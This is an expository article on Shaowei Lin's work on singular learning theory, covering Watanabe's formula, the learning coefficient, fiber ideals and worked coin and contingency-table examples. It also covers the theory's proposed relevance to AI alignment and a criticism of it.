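# Shaowei Lin on singular learning theory and its relevance to alignment

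## Shaowei Lin's career and his account of singular learning theory

Shaowei Lin is a mathematician who has worked mainly in Singapore and California. His best-known research concerns singular learning theory (SLT), a theory of Bayesian learning that Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models in which different parameter settings can give exactly the same predictions. Neural networks are models of this kind, and the older large-sample theory of statistics does not cover them. Lin made one of SLT's central quantities, a measure of a model's effective complexity, easier to calculate, and he spent about two years explaining the theory to audiences new to it.

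AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, and some researchers in that field hope SLT will help them understand how large neural networks behave. Lin (2023) drew that connection himself in *Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit 2023*. However, alignment researchers mostly cite his much earlier doctoral thesis, *Algebraic Methods for Evaluating Integrals in Bayesian Statistics* (2011), and the slides he made around it, neither of which is about alignment.

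Lin took a bachelor's degree at Stanford and a PhD in mathematics at Berkeley, where his supervisor was Bernd Sturmfels, who works on the border of algebra and statistics. In his thesis, Lin thanks Watanabe, who had no formal part in the degree, for teaching him to approximate the functions central to singular learning theory by sums of squares. He also thanks the statistician Mathias Drton for pushing him to extend his results beyond discrete models. Singapore's Agency for Science, Technology and Research (A*STAR) helped to fund the doctorate, and Lin went to work there after a postdoc in California. According to a biography on AMiner, an index of researchers, he was deputy head for research in a sensing programme at A*STAR and then an assistant professor at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. The Topos Institute, a mathematical research institute, also lists two start-ups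 in his career, Cues.sg and Awecom.

By June 2023 he was writing for Topos, where he was Director of Research. The institute now lists him as an alumnus. *Action-Driven Processes for Continuous-Time Control* (He and Lin, October 2025) gives his most recent affiliation as Ukusan Pte Ltd, a company in Singapore. By then his interests had moved towards spiking neural networks, whose units communicate by discrete events in time, and software that comes with a proof of its correctness.

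### Choosing between models of a coin

In the thesis Lin introduces the subject with a coin. Someone tosses it 100 times and gets 53 heads. Is the coin fair?

The fair-coin model has no parameters, and it gives the observed sequence a probability of (1/2)^100, about 7.89 × 10⁻³¹. The biased-coin model has one parameter, the probability ω of heads, which can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Its best fit is at ω = 0.53, where the sequence has probability 9.45 × 10⁻³¹. A statistician who ranks models by their best fit, the *maximum likelihood*, will therefore choose the biased coin. The statistician would have made the same choice after any result except an exact split of 50 and 50, which produces a tie. A model that contains a smaller one can never fit worse than the smaller one, so this criterion overfits by always favouring the bigger model.

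The Bayesian alternative is the *marginal likelihood*, the probability a model gives to the data, averaged over all its parameter values with weights from a prior distribution. The fair-coin model has no parameters to average over, so its value stays at 7.89 × 10⁻³¹. With a uniform prior on ω, the biased coin's value drops to 1.17 × 10⁻³¹, so the fair coin's is now almost seven times as large.

The biased coin loses its advantage when its likelihood is averaged over the prior, because most values of ω fit these data very badly. At ω = 0.7 the likelihood is already less than a five-hundredth of its peak, yet the prior gives that value as much weight as 0.53. Only a narrow band around the peak contributes much to the average. The likelihood there is close to a Gaussian bump with standard deviation 0.05, and the area under such a bump is its height times about 0.125. Multiplying 9.45 × 10⁻³¹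 by 0.125 gives 1.18 × 10⁻³¹, very nearly the exact answer. Because only a small share of the prior is on values that fit the data well, the averaging itself penalizes the extra parameter, and no separate penalty has to be added by hand.

This also shows how the penalty grows. The bump's width shrinks in proportion to 1/√N as the number N of observations rises. With d parameters there are d such widths to multiply, which gives a factor of N^(−d/2). Taking logarithms (natural ones, here and below) yields the *Bayesian information criterion*, or BIC, which Gideon Schwarz proposed in 1978:

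log marginal likelihood ≈ log maximum likelihood − (d/2) log N

For the biased coin, the BIC penalty is a factor of 1/√100, or 0.1, while the true factor is 0.124. BIC omits constant factors, so this is about as close as one could expect. It is appealing because it requires only the best fit and the number of parameters.

### Regular and singular models

The BIC rests on the likelihood having a single peak with a Gaussian shape. To say when that holds, Lin needs a way to measure how far a model's distribution p lies from the true distribution q. He uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, for which he later came to prefer the name *relative information*:

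K(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log( q(x) / p(x) )

This is the average, under the true distribution, of the log ratio of the true probability to the model's. For continuous data, an integral replaces the sum. The average is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. It is not symmetric, so "distance", as Lin sometimes calls it in his slides, is slightly imprecise. For a fair coin and a model with ω = 0.53, it is about 0.0018 per toss, which is why a hundred tosses are hardly enough to tell the two apart.

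Relative information is a function of the model's parameters, and it is zero, its minimum, wherever the model matches the truth. The *Fisher information matrix* gives the curvature of this function at a true parameter. In his Chicago talk, *What is Singular Learning Theory?* (2011), Lin gives the standard definition. A model is *regular* if it is identifiable, meaning different parameters always give different distributions, and if its Fisher information matrix is positive definite everywhere, meaning the function curves upwards in every direction. A model that fails either condition is *singular*.

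Another coin example illustrates the failure. Somebody flips a coin with a blue side and a red side, which lands blue with probability t. If it lands blue, they toss a fair coin, and if it lands red, they toss a biased coin that lands heads with probability ω. The observer sees only the result of the second toss, which is heads with probability t/2 + (1 − t)ω.

Suppose that heads and tails are equally likely. Then the parameters are correct whenever ω = 1/2, because both coins are fair, or t = 1, because nobody tosses the biased coin. These true parameters form two line segments that meet in a T. Moving along either segment changes nothing the observer could detect, so the landscape is flat in that direction and the Fisher matrix has a zero where a regular model would have positive curvature.

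A model can be singular even when it has no redundant parameters. In *Understanding the Curse of Singularities in Machine Learning* (2012), a talk at UC Davis, Lin gives the example of two Gaussian measurements with means ω² and ω³. Because ω³ determines ω, no two parameter values give the same distribution. But at ω = 0 both means have zero derivative, so the Fisher information vanishes and the model is singular at that one point.

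Singular models are common. Lin usually lists mixtures, neural networks and hidden Markov models as examples, and he says that hidden variables, such as the colour of the first coin, often make a model singular.

### An integral with no Gaussian peak

Lin's favourite demonstration is a short integral, which he served as an "appetizer" in *Singular Learning Theory* (2011), his talk at the American Institute of Mathematics:

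Z(N) = ∫∫ (1 − x²y²)^(N/2) dx dy, over the unit square

The integral Z(N) comes from the example of the coin with the hidden colour. Substituting ω = (1 + x)/2 and t = 1 − y makes the probability of heads (1 + xy)/2. If the true probability of heads is 1/2, the relative information is −½ log(1 − x²y²). Multiplying this by −N and exponentiating gives the integrand. Z(N) is therefore an idealised marginal likelihood, with the sample's actual log ratios replaced by their expected value.

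The Gaussian method (the *Laplace approximation*) would expand −½ log(1 − x²y²) around its minimum, keep the quadratic part, and divide by the square root of the determinant of the matrix of second derivatives. But near the origin the function is about x²y²/2, which has no quadratic part. Every second derivative at the origin is zero, so the determinant is zero and the method divides by zero. Changing coordinates won't produce a Gaussian either, because the integrand has no isolated peak. It equals 1 all along both axes, so its graph over the square has a pair of ridges.

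The answer can still be worked out by hand. Only the product s = xy matters. The part of the square where that product lies between s and s + ds has area −log s ds, so the double integral reduces to a single integral of (1 − s²)^(N/2) times −log s. For large N the factor (1 − s²)^(N/2) is half of a Gaussian bump, with a width of order 1/√N, and across most of that bump −log s is roughly ½ log N. Multiplying the two gives the leading term:

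Z(N) ≈ √(π/8) · N^(−1/2) · log N

For a regular model with two parameters, the integral would be a constant times N^(−1). The singular integral falls much more slowly as N grows because a far larger share of the parameter space gives distributions close to the true distribution. The extra log N comes from where the ridges cross.

### Watanabe's formula

Watanabe's theorem covers all such cases at once. Write L(N) for the marginal likelihood of N observations x₁, …, x_N from a true distribution q that the model contains. Under mild technical conditions,

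log L(N) = Σ log q(xᵢ) − λ log N + (θ − 1) log log N + R(N)

The sum on the right is the fit term, the log probability of the data under the true distribution. It grows in proportion to N but is the same for every model that contains the truth, so the term −λ log N distinguishes these models. The *learning coefficient* λ measures how quickly the well-fitting share of the parameter space shrinks as data accumulate. The *multiplicity* θ is a positive whole number that sets the size of a much smaller correction in log log N. The remainder R(N) is random because it depends on the sample, but its average converges to a constant.

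Both λ and θ can be found from the idealised integral Z(N), which for large N behaves like a constant times N^(−λ) (log N)^(θ − 1). This result is not trivial, because L(N), unlike Z(N), depends on the random sample. Lin distinguishes the two in a remark in the thesis. Algebraic geometers call the pair (λ, θ) the *real log canonical threshold*.

A regular model with d parameters has λ = d/2 and θ = 1, so the log log term disappears and the formula reduces to the BIC. The coin with the hidden colour, when heads and tails are equally likely, has λ = 1/2 and θ = 2. At N = 10,000 the BIC would subtract 9.2 for its two parameters, while the correct penalty, leaving constants aside, is about 2.4. The ordinary biased coin has only one parameter, but its penalty is larger, at ½ log N, or 4.6. Counting parameters therefore overstates the complexity of the hidden-colour coin and wrongly ranks it as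 more complex than the biased coin.

In *Singular Learning Theory Part II* (2013), slides for a course at Notre Dame, Lin compares three landscapes with two parameters. The round bowl x² + y² has λ = 1, the crossed valleys (xy)² have λ = 1/2, and (y² − x³)², whose valley floor comes to a sharp cusp, has λ = 5/12. Lin also gives d/2 as a general upper limit on λ, so with a prior that is positive everywhere, singularities can only lower the penalty.

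The learning coefficient depends on both the model and the true distribution, so speaking of "the" learning coefficient of a network can mislead. In the UC Davis example, the penalty is ¼ log N if the true parameter is exactly 0 and ½ log N otherwise. With real data, we don't know which case applies, and Lin warns that the BIC does badly when the best estimate is close to 0 but not equal to it. The formula describes the limit as N goes to infinity, and in this example the penalty jumps at 0, where a finite sample is most ambiguous.

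In a sample, the average log ratio between truth and model scatters around the relative information K. The natural way to control the scatter is to divide it by √(K/N) and apply a central limit theorem, but this fails at the true parameters, which matter most, because K = 0 there. Watanabe solved this with *resolution of singularities*, a theorem that Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964. It guarantees a change of coordinates after which K is, near each point, a product of even powers of the coordinates. The factor that vanished then cancels, and the rescaled noise converges to a Gaussian process even across the set where K is zero. Lin notes in the thesis that the formula for log L(N) can be proved without the resolution, and that the resolution is useful mainly for calculating λ and θ.

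### What Lin stressed, and who read him

Between September 2011 and May 2013 Lin gave versions of this account at McGill, Chicago, the University of Washington, Penn State, Stanford, UC Davis and Notre Dame. The talk with the "appetizer" opened his part in a week-long workshop that Watanabe, Sturmfels and the statistician Russell Steele organised in Palo Alto in December 2011. Lin adapted his introduction to each audience. At Stanford, where the audience was interested in very large data sets, *Studying Model Asymptotics with Singular Learning Theory* (2012) began with linear regression and the penalties that statisticians add to keep most coefficients at zero. It then presented Watanabe's terms as another penalty, whose size varies across the parameter space. At UC Davis the theme was a "curse of singularities", a play on the curse of dimensionality. Lin argued there that the Laplace approximation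 works well in many dimensions as long as the landscape is smooth, but fails at singularities.

The Notre Dame course was the most elementary. The university's *Undergraduate Summer School Mini-Courses* (2013) page lists some abstract algebra as background but no statistics, and it provides four days of problem sets and three sets of slides.

In nearly all of this material, Lin presents Watanabe's formula as a BIC for singular models, and the result about the rescaled noise as a central limit theorem for them. He is equally insistent that, although suitable coordinates exist by Hironaka's theorem, finding them for relative information, which is not a polynomial, is the hardest calculation in the subject. In his own research, he approaches that calculation using *fiber ideals*, sets of polynomials that stand in for relative information. He says little about neural networks beyond including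 them in lists of singular models. His examples are mostly coins, small tables of counts and Gaussian variables, for which he can finish the algebra.

Shaowei Lin's thesis and slides have stayed in use. LessWrong, a forum where much alignment research appears, has a *Singular Learning Theory* page with a reading list from an online seminar. The list gives Watanabe's two textbooks as the canonical references and includes Lin's thesis among the introductory ones, along with several master's theses from 2021 and 2022. In *Understanding the fundamental integral in singular learning* (December 2024), David Kewei Lin tested a claim from Shaowei Lin's slides on simple cases, with some help from Shaowei Lin's exercises, and found a small mistake. The slides state a basic theorem for integrals over all non-negative numbers, but the theorem needs a bounded region, because even in the simplest case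 with two variables, e^(−Nxy), the unbounded integral is infinite. He found the missing condition in Shaowei Lin's thesis, which states it correctly.

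## Computing how complex a singular model is

Finding λ and θ takes one line of arithmetic once a change of coordinates has turned relative information into a monomial (a product of powers of the coordinates, up to a factor that is never zero). General algorithms can find such a change of coordinates, but they can be prohibitively slow on sums or integrals of logarithms.

The models themselves are often much simpler. For instance, the hidden-colour coin's probability of heads is a polynomial in its two parameters. In *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals*, Lin (2010) showed how to do the whole calculation with such polynomials when a model has finitely many outcomes. In the thesis a year later, Lin extended the method to a wider class that includes Gaussian models.

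### From logarithms to a monomial

The first step is to get rid of the logarithm. When a ratio r is close to 1, the quantity −log r + r − 1 lies between two positive multiples of (r − 1)². Put r = pᵢ/qᵢ, the model's probability of outcome i over the true one, multiply by qᵢ and add up over the outcomes. The linear terms cancel because both sets of probabilities sum to 1, and near any true parameter this leaves

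c₁ Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)² ≤ K ≤ c₂ Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)²

for some positive constants c₁ and c₂, provided that every qᵢ is positive. The constants are harmless. Multiplying K by c in the integral Z(N) has the same effect as multiplying N by c, which only adds log c to log N. So the sum of squares has the same λ and θ as relative information, and it is a polynomial whenever the model's probabilities are.

Next, Lin replaces the polynomials pᵢ − qᵢ with the *ideal* they generate, which consists of all the functions obtained by multiplying them by analytic functions and adding the results. In his thesis he calls this the *fiber ideal*, because its common zeros are the "fiber" of parameters that give the true distribution. If two lists of functions generate the same ideal, each function in one list is a combination of those in the other with bounded coefficients, so the two sums of squares are within constant factors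 of each other and share the same λ and θ. One can therefore replace awkward generators with simpler ones. For the hidden-colour coin with equally likely heads and tails, the generators are p(heads) − 1/2 and p(tails) − 1/2. Each is the negative of the other, so one is enough, and in the coordinates x and y of the previous section it is xy/2.

That ideal is already monomial. Others need a change of variables, which introduces a Jacobian determinant into the integral because it rescales volume. For example, the ideal generated by x and y belongs to a regular model with two parameters. Substituting y = xv turns the generators into x and xv. The second is a multiple of the first, so x alone generates the ideal. The Jacobian of this substitution is also x. By Hironaka's theorem, enough substitutions of this kind always produce a monomial with exponents κ₁, …, κ_d and a Jacobian with exponents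 τ₁, …, τ_d, up to nonzero factors.

The last step uses a *zeta function*. For an ideal with generators f₁, …, f_r and a prior φ, it is

ζ(z) = ∫ (f₁² + … + f_r²)^(−z/2) φ(ω) dω

As z increases from zero, the integrand blows up faster and faster near the true parameters, until at some value of z the integral becomes infinite. This value is the smallest *pole* of the zeta function. In one variable, with generator ω^κ and Jacobian ω^τ, the integral from 0 to 1 is

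∫ ω^(−κz) ω^τ dω = 1/(τ + 1 − κz)

and the pole is at z = (τ + 1)/κ. With several variables there is one such ratio for each coordinate. The smallest ratio is the threshold of the ideal, and θ is the number of coordinates that tie for it. The zeta function and Z(N) carry the same information because both are integral transforms of the *state density*, which records how much parameter volume lies at each level of relative information.

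The exponent in this zeta function is −z/2 because squaring the generators doubles their powers, so the threshold of the ideal is 2λ, not λ. When Lin applies the resolution directly to relative information, he writes the monomial with exponents 2κ, which gives the equivalent rule λ = (τ + 1)/2κ. For the ideal generated by x and y, κ = 1 and τ = 1, so 2λ = 2 and λ = 1, as expected for two regular parameters. For the hidden-colour coin, both coordinates have κ = 1 and τ = 0, so (τ + 1)/κ = 1 for each. This gives λ = 1/2 and θ = 2, in agreement with the direct integration.

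This computation applies only near one true parameter. To get the model's learning coefficient, one has to repeat it along the whole fiber and keep the smallest result. Lin presents this attention to individual points, particularly those on the boundary of the parameter space, as his main departure from Watanabe's treatment. Finding the point with the smallest threshold is itself a hard problem. Lin conjectured that, for a smooth positive prior, this point is always among those where the function vanishes to the highest order.

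### A bound from a picture

When the right substitution is not obvious, λ can still be bounded without one. With two variables, each monomial that occurs in the ideal corresponds to a point in the plane, so x³y becomes (3, 1). The *Newton polyhedron* of the ideal is the smallest convex region that contains these points and everything above and to the right of each. If the diagonal from the origin enters this region at (l, l), then 2λ is at most 1/l. If earlier substitutions have left a Jacobian with exponents τ, the direction (τ₁ + 1, τ₂ + 1) replaces the diagonal. Varchenko invented the method for single functions, Watanabe and Yamazaki applied it to statistical models, and Lin extended it to ideals.

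One of Lin's examples, (x + y)² + y⁴, shows that the bound can be too high. The generators are x + y and y², so the lowest marked points are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The diagonal enters halfway between them, at l = 1/2, which gives λ ≤ 1, no better than parameter counting. Substituting u = x + y changes the generators to u and y² and the points to (1, 0) and (0, 2). The diagonal now enters at l = 2/3, which gives the correct value, λ = 3/4. The first bound was too high because the function grows only like a fourth power along the line x = −y, and the marked points in the original coordinates don't reflect this.

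The bound is exact for every ideal generated by monomials. More generally, it is exact under a condition Lin calls *sos-nondegeneracy*, where "sos" stands for sum of squares. The condition applies to each bounded face of the polyhedron. When the generators are reduced to their terms on that face, they must have no common real zero at which every coordinate is nonzero. In the example, the face from (1, 0) to (0, 1) leaves only x + y, which is zero at (1, −1), so the condition fails. It holds after the substitution.

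An upper bound on λ also bounds the complexity penalty for large samples, so even a loose one is informative. Lin derives a quick bound that uses only first derivatives. If the matrix of derivatives of the generators has rank r at a true parameter, then λ ≤ (r + d)/4. A regular model has r = d, which gives the usual d/2. Where the two segments of the hidden-colour coin cross, r = 0 and d = 2, and the bound of 1/2 is exact.

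### The 132 patients

Lin's main test case is a small table of data on 132 patients with schizophrenia. Evans, Gilula and Guttman had used the data to study whether the length of a patient's hospital stay was associated with how often relatives visited.

| | 2 to 10 years | 10 to 20 years | 20 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visited regularly | 43 | 16 | 3 |
| Visited rarely | 6 | 11 | 10 |
| Visited never | 9 | 18 | 16 |

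The model supposes that the patients belong to two unobserved groups and that within each group visits and length of stay are independent. The probability of the cell in row i and column j is then

p_ij = t aᵢ bⱼ + (1 − t) cᵢ dⱼ

Here t is the share of patients in the first group, a and b are its distributions over the rows and columns, and c and d are those of the second group. Each distribution has two free numbers, so with t there are nine parameters. Each group's table is a matrix of rank one, so the mixture has rank at most two.

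Judging an approximation to the marginal likelihood requires the true value, which is rarely available for an integral over nine dimensions. It is available here because Lin, Sturmfels and Xu (2009), in *Marginal Likelihood Integrals for Mixtures of Independence Models*, found a way to compute such integrals exactly for small samples. The likelihood is a product of 132 polynomial factors. Multiplied out, it becomes a sum of monomials, and the integral of each monomial over the possible probabilities is a ratio of factorials, so the answer is an exact fraction. The many terms make the computation slow. According to the 2008 preprint, the patients' integral had 34,177,836 terms after like terms were merged, and it took 16 days. A 4×4 table with only 40 observations took 15 hours. Evans and his co-authors had dismissed closed-form expressions as too complicated to be useful even for modest samples.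 Lin and his co-authors disagreed, mainly because exact values provide a "gold standard" for checking faster methods.

For the asymptotic estimate, Lin had to choose a true distribution. The observed table has rank three, so the model cannot reproduce it. He instead used the model's maximum likelihood table, which differs from the data by less than 0.13 patients in every cell. He then worked out the fiber ideal by hand. At a typical rank-two table, a change of variables turns it into an ideal generated by seven coordinates, so 2λ = 7.

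| Estimate of the log marginal likelihood | Penalty | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Exact integration | | −273.19 |
| Lin, with λ = 7/2 | 3.5 log N | −275.92 |
| BIC with eight parameters | 4 log N | −278.36 |
| BIC with nine parameters | 4.5 log N | −280.80 |

These values leave out a combinatorial constant that is the same in every row. The nine-parameter BIC understates the marginal likelihood by a factor of about 2,000, and Lin's estimate understates it by a factor of about 15, which is still large enough to matter when comparing two close models. Much of the remaining error presumably comes from the constant term, which the estimate ignores. In the thesis, Lin says that including this term would improve the result, and he gives procedures for computing such constants. The eight-parameter BIC also comes from the thesis, which sets d = 8 where the 2010 paper sets d = 9.

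It is less clear that the example demonstrates anything about singularities. A 3×3 table has nine entries, which must sum to 1, and a table of rank two has determinant zero, so seven degrees of freedom are left. The coefficient 7/2 is half that number, as it would be for a regular model. Near a typical rank-two table, the model is a regular seven-parameter model with two superfluous parameters. Using the dimension of the set of tables in the BIC, instead of the number of parameters, gives −275.92 without any algebraic geometry.

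The singular case is a true table of rank one, in which visits and length of stay are independent. Lin finds λ = 5/2 there, and his case analysis explains why. The model can produce an independent table in several ways. The two groups may have identical distributions, which gives an ideal with threshold 6. If instead one group is empty, its four parameters have no effect. Only the other group's four parameters and the share t matter, so the threshold is 5. λ is half the smallest threshold, which is 5/2. Counting the whole model's dimensions would not give this value, because the model has the same dimension whichever table is true.

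Boundaries, by contrast, raise λ. Zeros in certain cells of the true table force some parameters to the edge of their range, where less of the surrounding volume is available. Lin shows that λ rises to 4 for some rank-two tables with such zeros, and to 9/2, the value given by parameter counting, for others.

### What the calculation needs

Calculating λ requires knowing the true distribution, but anyone who knew it would have little need to select a model. In the patient example, λ is 5/2 if visits and length of stay are independent and 7/2 if they are not, which is what the study was meant to determine. Lin calls using the maximum likelihood table "admittedly simplistic", because noise will almost surely make that table rank two even when the truth is rank one. The procedure would thus return 7/2 nearly every time. For these data that is probably right, since the best independent table has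 a log likelihood about 19 lower than the best rank-two table. With weaker evidence it could easily be wrong. Lin refers readers to Drton and Plummer, who discussed this circularity and proposed estimating the marginal likelihood as a weighted average of the contributions from all the possible true distributions.

The thesis itself gives a partial answer. For exponential families, a broad class that includes discrete and Gaussian models, Lin drops the true distribution and studies how the integral behaves if the observed proportions stay fixed while the sample grows. The same fiber-ideal calculation then applies if the model can match the observed proportions exactly. The hidden-colour coin model can always do this, but the model for the patients' table can't, which is why Lin needed the substitute.

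One might object that real data almost never fall exactly on a singular point, so that the singular formula would hardly ever be used. Lin replies with the hidden-colour coin. When the observed share of heads q is above 1/2, the integral is approximately

√(2πq(1 − q)) · log(1/(2q − 1)) · N^(−1/2)

with no log N in sight. But the constant grows without limit as q approaches 1/2. At q = 1/2 + 1/N it is itself of order log N, and apart from a factor of two the result is the same as at the singular point. So data close to a singularity behave much as if they were on it, and the effect shows up in the constant that BIC throws away. This is a good reason to care about singular points. It is also a reason to distrust any approximation that reports only λ and θ.

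The main limitation is the amount of work people must do by hand. In 2010 Lin wrote that no programs existed for computing real log canonical thresholds, and that the statistical problems were too big for existing software that resolves singularities. His own library, written for the algebra system Singular, draws Newton polyhedra and checks for nondegeneracy, but people still have to find the substitutions. For the patients example, which has nine parameters, working through the effects of the boundary alone fills an appendix with separate cases. Lin cites exact values that Aoyagi, Watanabe and Yamazaki found for particular families, including some mixtures and reduced-rank regression, which amounts to a neural network with one hidden layer and no nonlinearity. None of this is close to a method for arbitrary large networks.

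### From algebra to sampling

Exact integration may also offer a way to find the threshold λ numerically. In the 2008 preprint, Lin and his co-authors took a mixture of two coins, each tossed four times, for which the theory predicts λ = 3/4 when the true coin is fair. They computed the integral exactly at sample sizes from 16 to 128, with the data in their expected proportions, and measured how fast its logarithm fell. The coefficient implied by successive differences rises from about 0.70 to about 0.73, which is consistent with a slow approach to 3/4. They suggested that this comparison could be reversed and developed into a technique that uses exact integrals to find the threshold.

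Nobody can compute the integral for a large model, but its rate of change is easier to estimate. Differentiating log Z(N) with respect to N gives minus the average of K over parameters drawn with probability proportional to e^(−NK) times the prior. Since log Z(N) behaves like −λ log N, that average is close to λ/N. So one can estimate λ by drawing parameters from this distribution, measuring how much worse they fit on average than the best parameters, and multiplying by N.

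Edmund Lau and colleagues built a practical estimator on this principle in 2023. It starts from a trained network's parameters and samples around them with a noisy form of gradient descent, while a penalty keeps the samples from drifting away. It estimates the *local learning coefficient*, which is the counterpart, for one neighbourhood, of the pointwise thresholds in Lin's 2010 paper. It needs no fiber ideal or polynomial, so it can be run on networks far too complex to work out by hand. But the estimate depends on how well the sampler explores a loss landscape full of flat valleys, and on settings such as the step size and the strength of the penalty. Models whose coefficients are known exactly, such as networks with only linear layers, are therefore valuable for testing the sampler's accuracy.

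## The 2023 summit, the case for alignment, and his later safety work

Singular learning theory reached AI alignment without much help from Lin. In *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (Filan, 2024), Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, recalled that when he first read Watanabe, only a very small community, mostly in Japan, worked on the theory. Lin was the only person he named outside it. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who was interested in alignment, later wrote to Murfet to ask what the theory could contribute. Murfet at first replied that he didn't think it was useful. He changed his mind after reading more about alignment, and by the middle of 2023 he had some preliminary ideas for using the theory to study how structure develops in a network during training.

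The Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit took place that June. Lin announced it on the Topos blog for 19 June to 1 July, with a week of tutorials streamed from the institute followed by a week of research talks in Berkeley. Besides Lin and Murfet, the advertised speakers included Gietelink Oldenziel, Susan Wei and Jesse Hoogland, who went on to co-found Timaeus, an organisation that applies the theory to AI safety.

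The announcement contains the only case for alignment under Lin's name. He defines alignment broadly enough to cover systems more intelligent than people. He argues that understanding what knowledge and computation a system contains, and how it acquired them, helps to align it. Singular learning theory is relevant because the parameters that best fit the truth form a geometric set, and resolving the singularities of that set gives properties of the learning algorithm, such as its generalisation error. Lin hopes that people can use the same methods to understand what happens during learning and give the resulting AI desirable traits. He says this understanding "will not solve AI alignment on its own", but he expects significant progress on alignment to require radical breakthroughs in that understanding.

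This was an invitation to a joint event, so some of the reasoning may be the other organisers'. It doesn't include an explanation from Lin of how the geometry would reveal what a network has learned. Knowing that takes much more than knowing the generalisation error, which is a single number that measures how badly a model predicts new data from the same source.

### What the level sets contain

Nearly all of the 23 slides in his own talk on 26 June, *All You Need Is Relative Information* (Lin, 2023), cover spiking networks and an algebraic account of relative information. But on one slide he claims that the level sets of relative information "unlock everything else", which bears directly on the gap. A level set is the set of all parameters at which relative information takes a given value. In the abstract, *All you need is relative information* (2023), he explains that these sets give state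 density functions, and that the Fourier, Laplace and Mellin transforms of those functions reveal different facets of a learning algorithm.

V(t) is the share of the parameter space, weighted by the prior, where relative information K is below t. Its derivative, v(t), is the state density. For small t, it measures how much of the space is nearly right.

Take K = x²y² on the unit square, which is the hidden-colour coin near its singular point, up to a factor of two. K is below t wherever xy is below √t. If x is less than √t, every y qualifies, and this strip has area √t. For larger x, y has to be below √t/x, which adds √t · log(1/√t). Altogether,

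V(t) = √t (1 + ½ log(1/t))

For the round bowl K = x² + y², the region below level t is a quarter disc with area πt/4 when t is at most 1. At t = 0.0001, 5.6% of the square lies below that level for the crossed valleys, compared with less than 0.008% for the bowl.

For small t, V(t) generally behaves like a constant times t^λ (log 1/t)^(θ−1). The exponents match the earlier calculations, with λ = 1/2 and θ = 2 for the valleys, and λ = 1 and θ = 1 for the bowl. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, describe λ as the number of bits it takes to specify a parameter that is half again closer to the truth. In the bowl, halving t halves the area, so it takes one bit. In the valleys, going from t = 0.0001 to 0.00005 takes 0.41 bits, and the number of bits per halving approaches one half only slowly because of the logarithm.

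The transforms recover the objects of the earlier sections. The valleys have state density v(t) = log(1/t)/(4√t). Its Laplace transform is the idealised marginal likelihood:

∫ e^(−Nt) v(t) dt ≈ (√π/4) · N^(−1/2) · log N

Its Mellin transform is the zeta function:

∫ t^(−z) v(t) dt = 1/(1 − 2z)²

This has a pole of order 2 at z = 1/2, so λ = 1/2 and θ = 2. The pole is at λ because the integrand contains K itself, whereas the zeta function of an ideal has its pole at 2λ. The Fourier transform is an oscillating version of the Laplace integral.

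So "everything else" includes λ, θ and the large-sample complexity penalty. It leaves out which parameters lie in each level set, which is a serious loss for anyone who wants to know what a network has learned. For example, K = x² and K = y² have the same state density on the unit square, since V(t) = √t for both, but the data determine x in one case and y in the other.

### From complexity to behaviour

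Researchers at Timaeus and elsewhere have tried to fill the gap by comparing the posterior weights of different solutions. Around each local minimum of the loss, the negative logarithm of the posterior weight is roughly nL + λ log n, where n is the number of examples, L is the average loss there and λ is the local learning coefficient. A less accurate solution can therefore have more posterior weight than a more accurate one if its λ is lower. If its loss is 0.001 higher per example and its λ is lower by 5, it has more weight until n reaches about 54,500, ignoring constants.

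Simon Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland, Murfet and colleagues made this a safety argument in *You Are What You Eat* (2025). They argue that most alignment methods work by shaping the training data, and that many data distributions may lead to simplistic and dangerous alternatives to the intended solution. Murfet had made a related point to Filan. If training writes some patterns in the data more deeply into a network than others, reasoning and planning may be among the deep ones, while the behaviour that safety training adds may be shallower and break first when conditions change. Murfet found this view of the problem sensible and deep, but he was more cautious about the solution, which is that singular learning theory might one day show which structures in a network are deep and which are shallow. He called that a motivating story without a lot of support so far, and found it hard to say exactly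 how it would help with alignment.

The argument about training data is better than the one in the announcement because it gives a reason geometry might matter for safety. But it depends on λ being related to the kind of function a network learns, and Joar Skalse, an AI safety researcher who had attended the summit, denied that the theory shows this.

### Skalse's objection

In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (November 2023), Skalse asks why a network with 500,000 parameters, trained on 50,000 images of handwritten digits, does well on new digits, when a polynomial with 500,000 coefficients fitted to 50,000 points would probably predict terribly. Redundant parameters can't explain the difference, because the network can also fit randomly labelled images. It must have a bias towards simple functions. As Skalse describes it, singular learning theory's explanation is that low-λ regions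 come to dominate the posterior and that low λ means a simple function, but he rejects the second claim.

His counterexample is a model with 15 parameters:

f(x) = w₁ + w₂w₃x + w₄w₅w₆x² + w₇w₈w₉w₁₀x³ + w₁₁w₁₂w₁₃w₁₄w₁₅x⁴

The functions f(x) = 1 and f(x) = x⁴ both fit a dataset with only one point, x = 1 and y = 1. Skalse says that x⁴ has the lower λ because more directions in parameter space leave it unchanged.

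Lin's method gives a different answer, assuming that enough data will eventually determine all five coefficients. A coefficient that must equal 1 contributes 1/2 to λ, and so does one that must equal 0, because a product of several separate variables has the same threshold as a single variable. Both functions therefore have λ = 5/2. Their multiplicities are 11 for the constant and 7 for x⁴, so the small log log term favours the constant. In this example the theory has a slight bias towards the simpler function, which is the opposite of what Skalse wanted.

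The objection still holds, as a model with one parameter shows. Let f(x) = w³ + (1 − w³)x⁴, with w uniform between 0 and 1. Every w fits the data point. At w = 0 the function is x⁴ and λ is 1/6, while at w = 1 it is the constant 1 and λ is 1/2. Over a fifth of the values of w give a function within 0.01 of x⁴ for all x between 0 and 1, but only a third of one per cent give one that close to the constant. So the more complicated function can have the lower λ, depending on how the model maps parameters to functions.

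Murfet conceded this in the discussion under *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*. He replied that the learning coefficient measures how much it takes to refine an almost correct parameter within a particular model, and was never meant to be an absolute measure of a function's complexity. In his view the theory comes close to explaining how a model with too many parameters can generalise at all, but he agreed that existing results are far from explaining why neural networks in particular generalise on natural data. He had met people at the Berkeley meeting who believed the theory had already explained this, and he accepted Skalse's complaint that some introductory posts encouraged that belief. He valued the theory for understanding phase transitions (abrupt changes in which solution dominates the posterior) and emergent structure, a use Skalse also thought promising.

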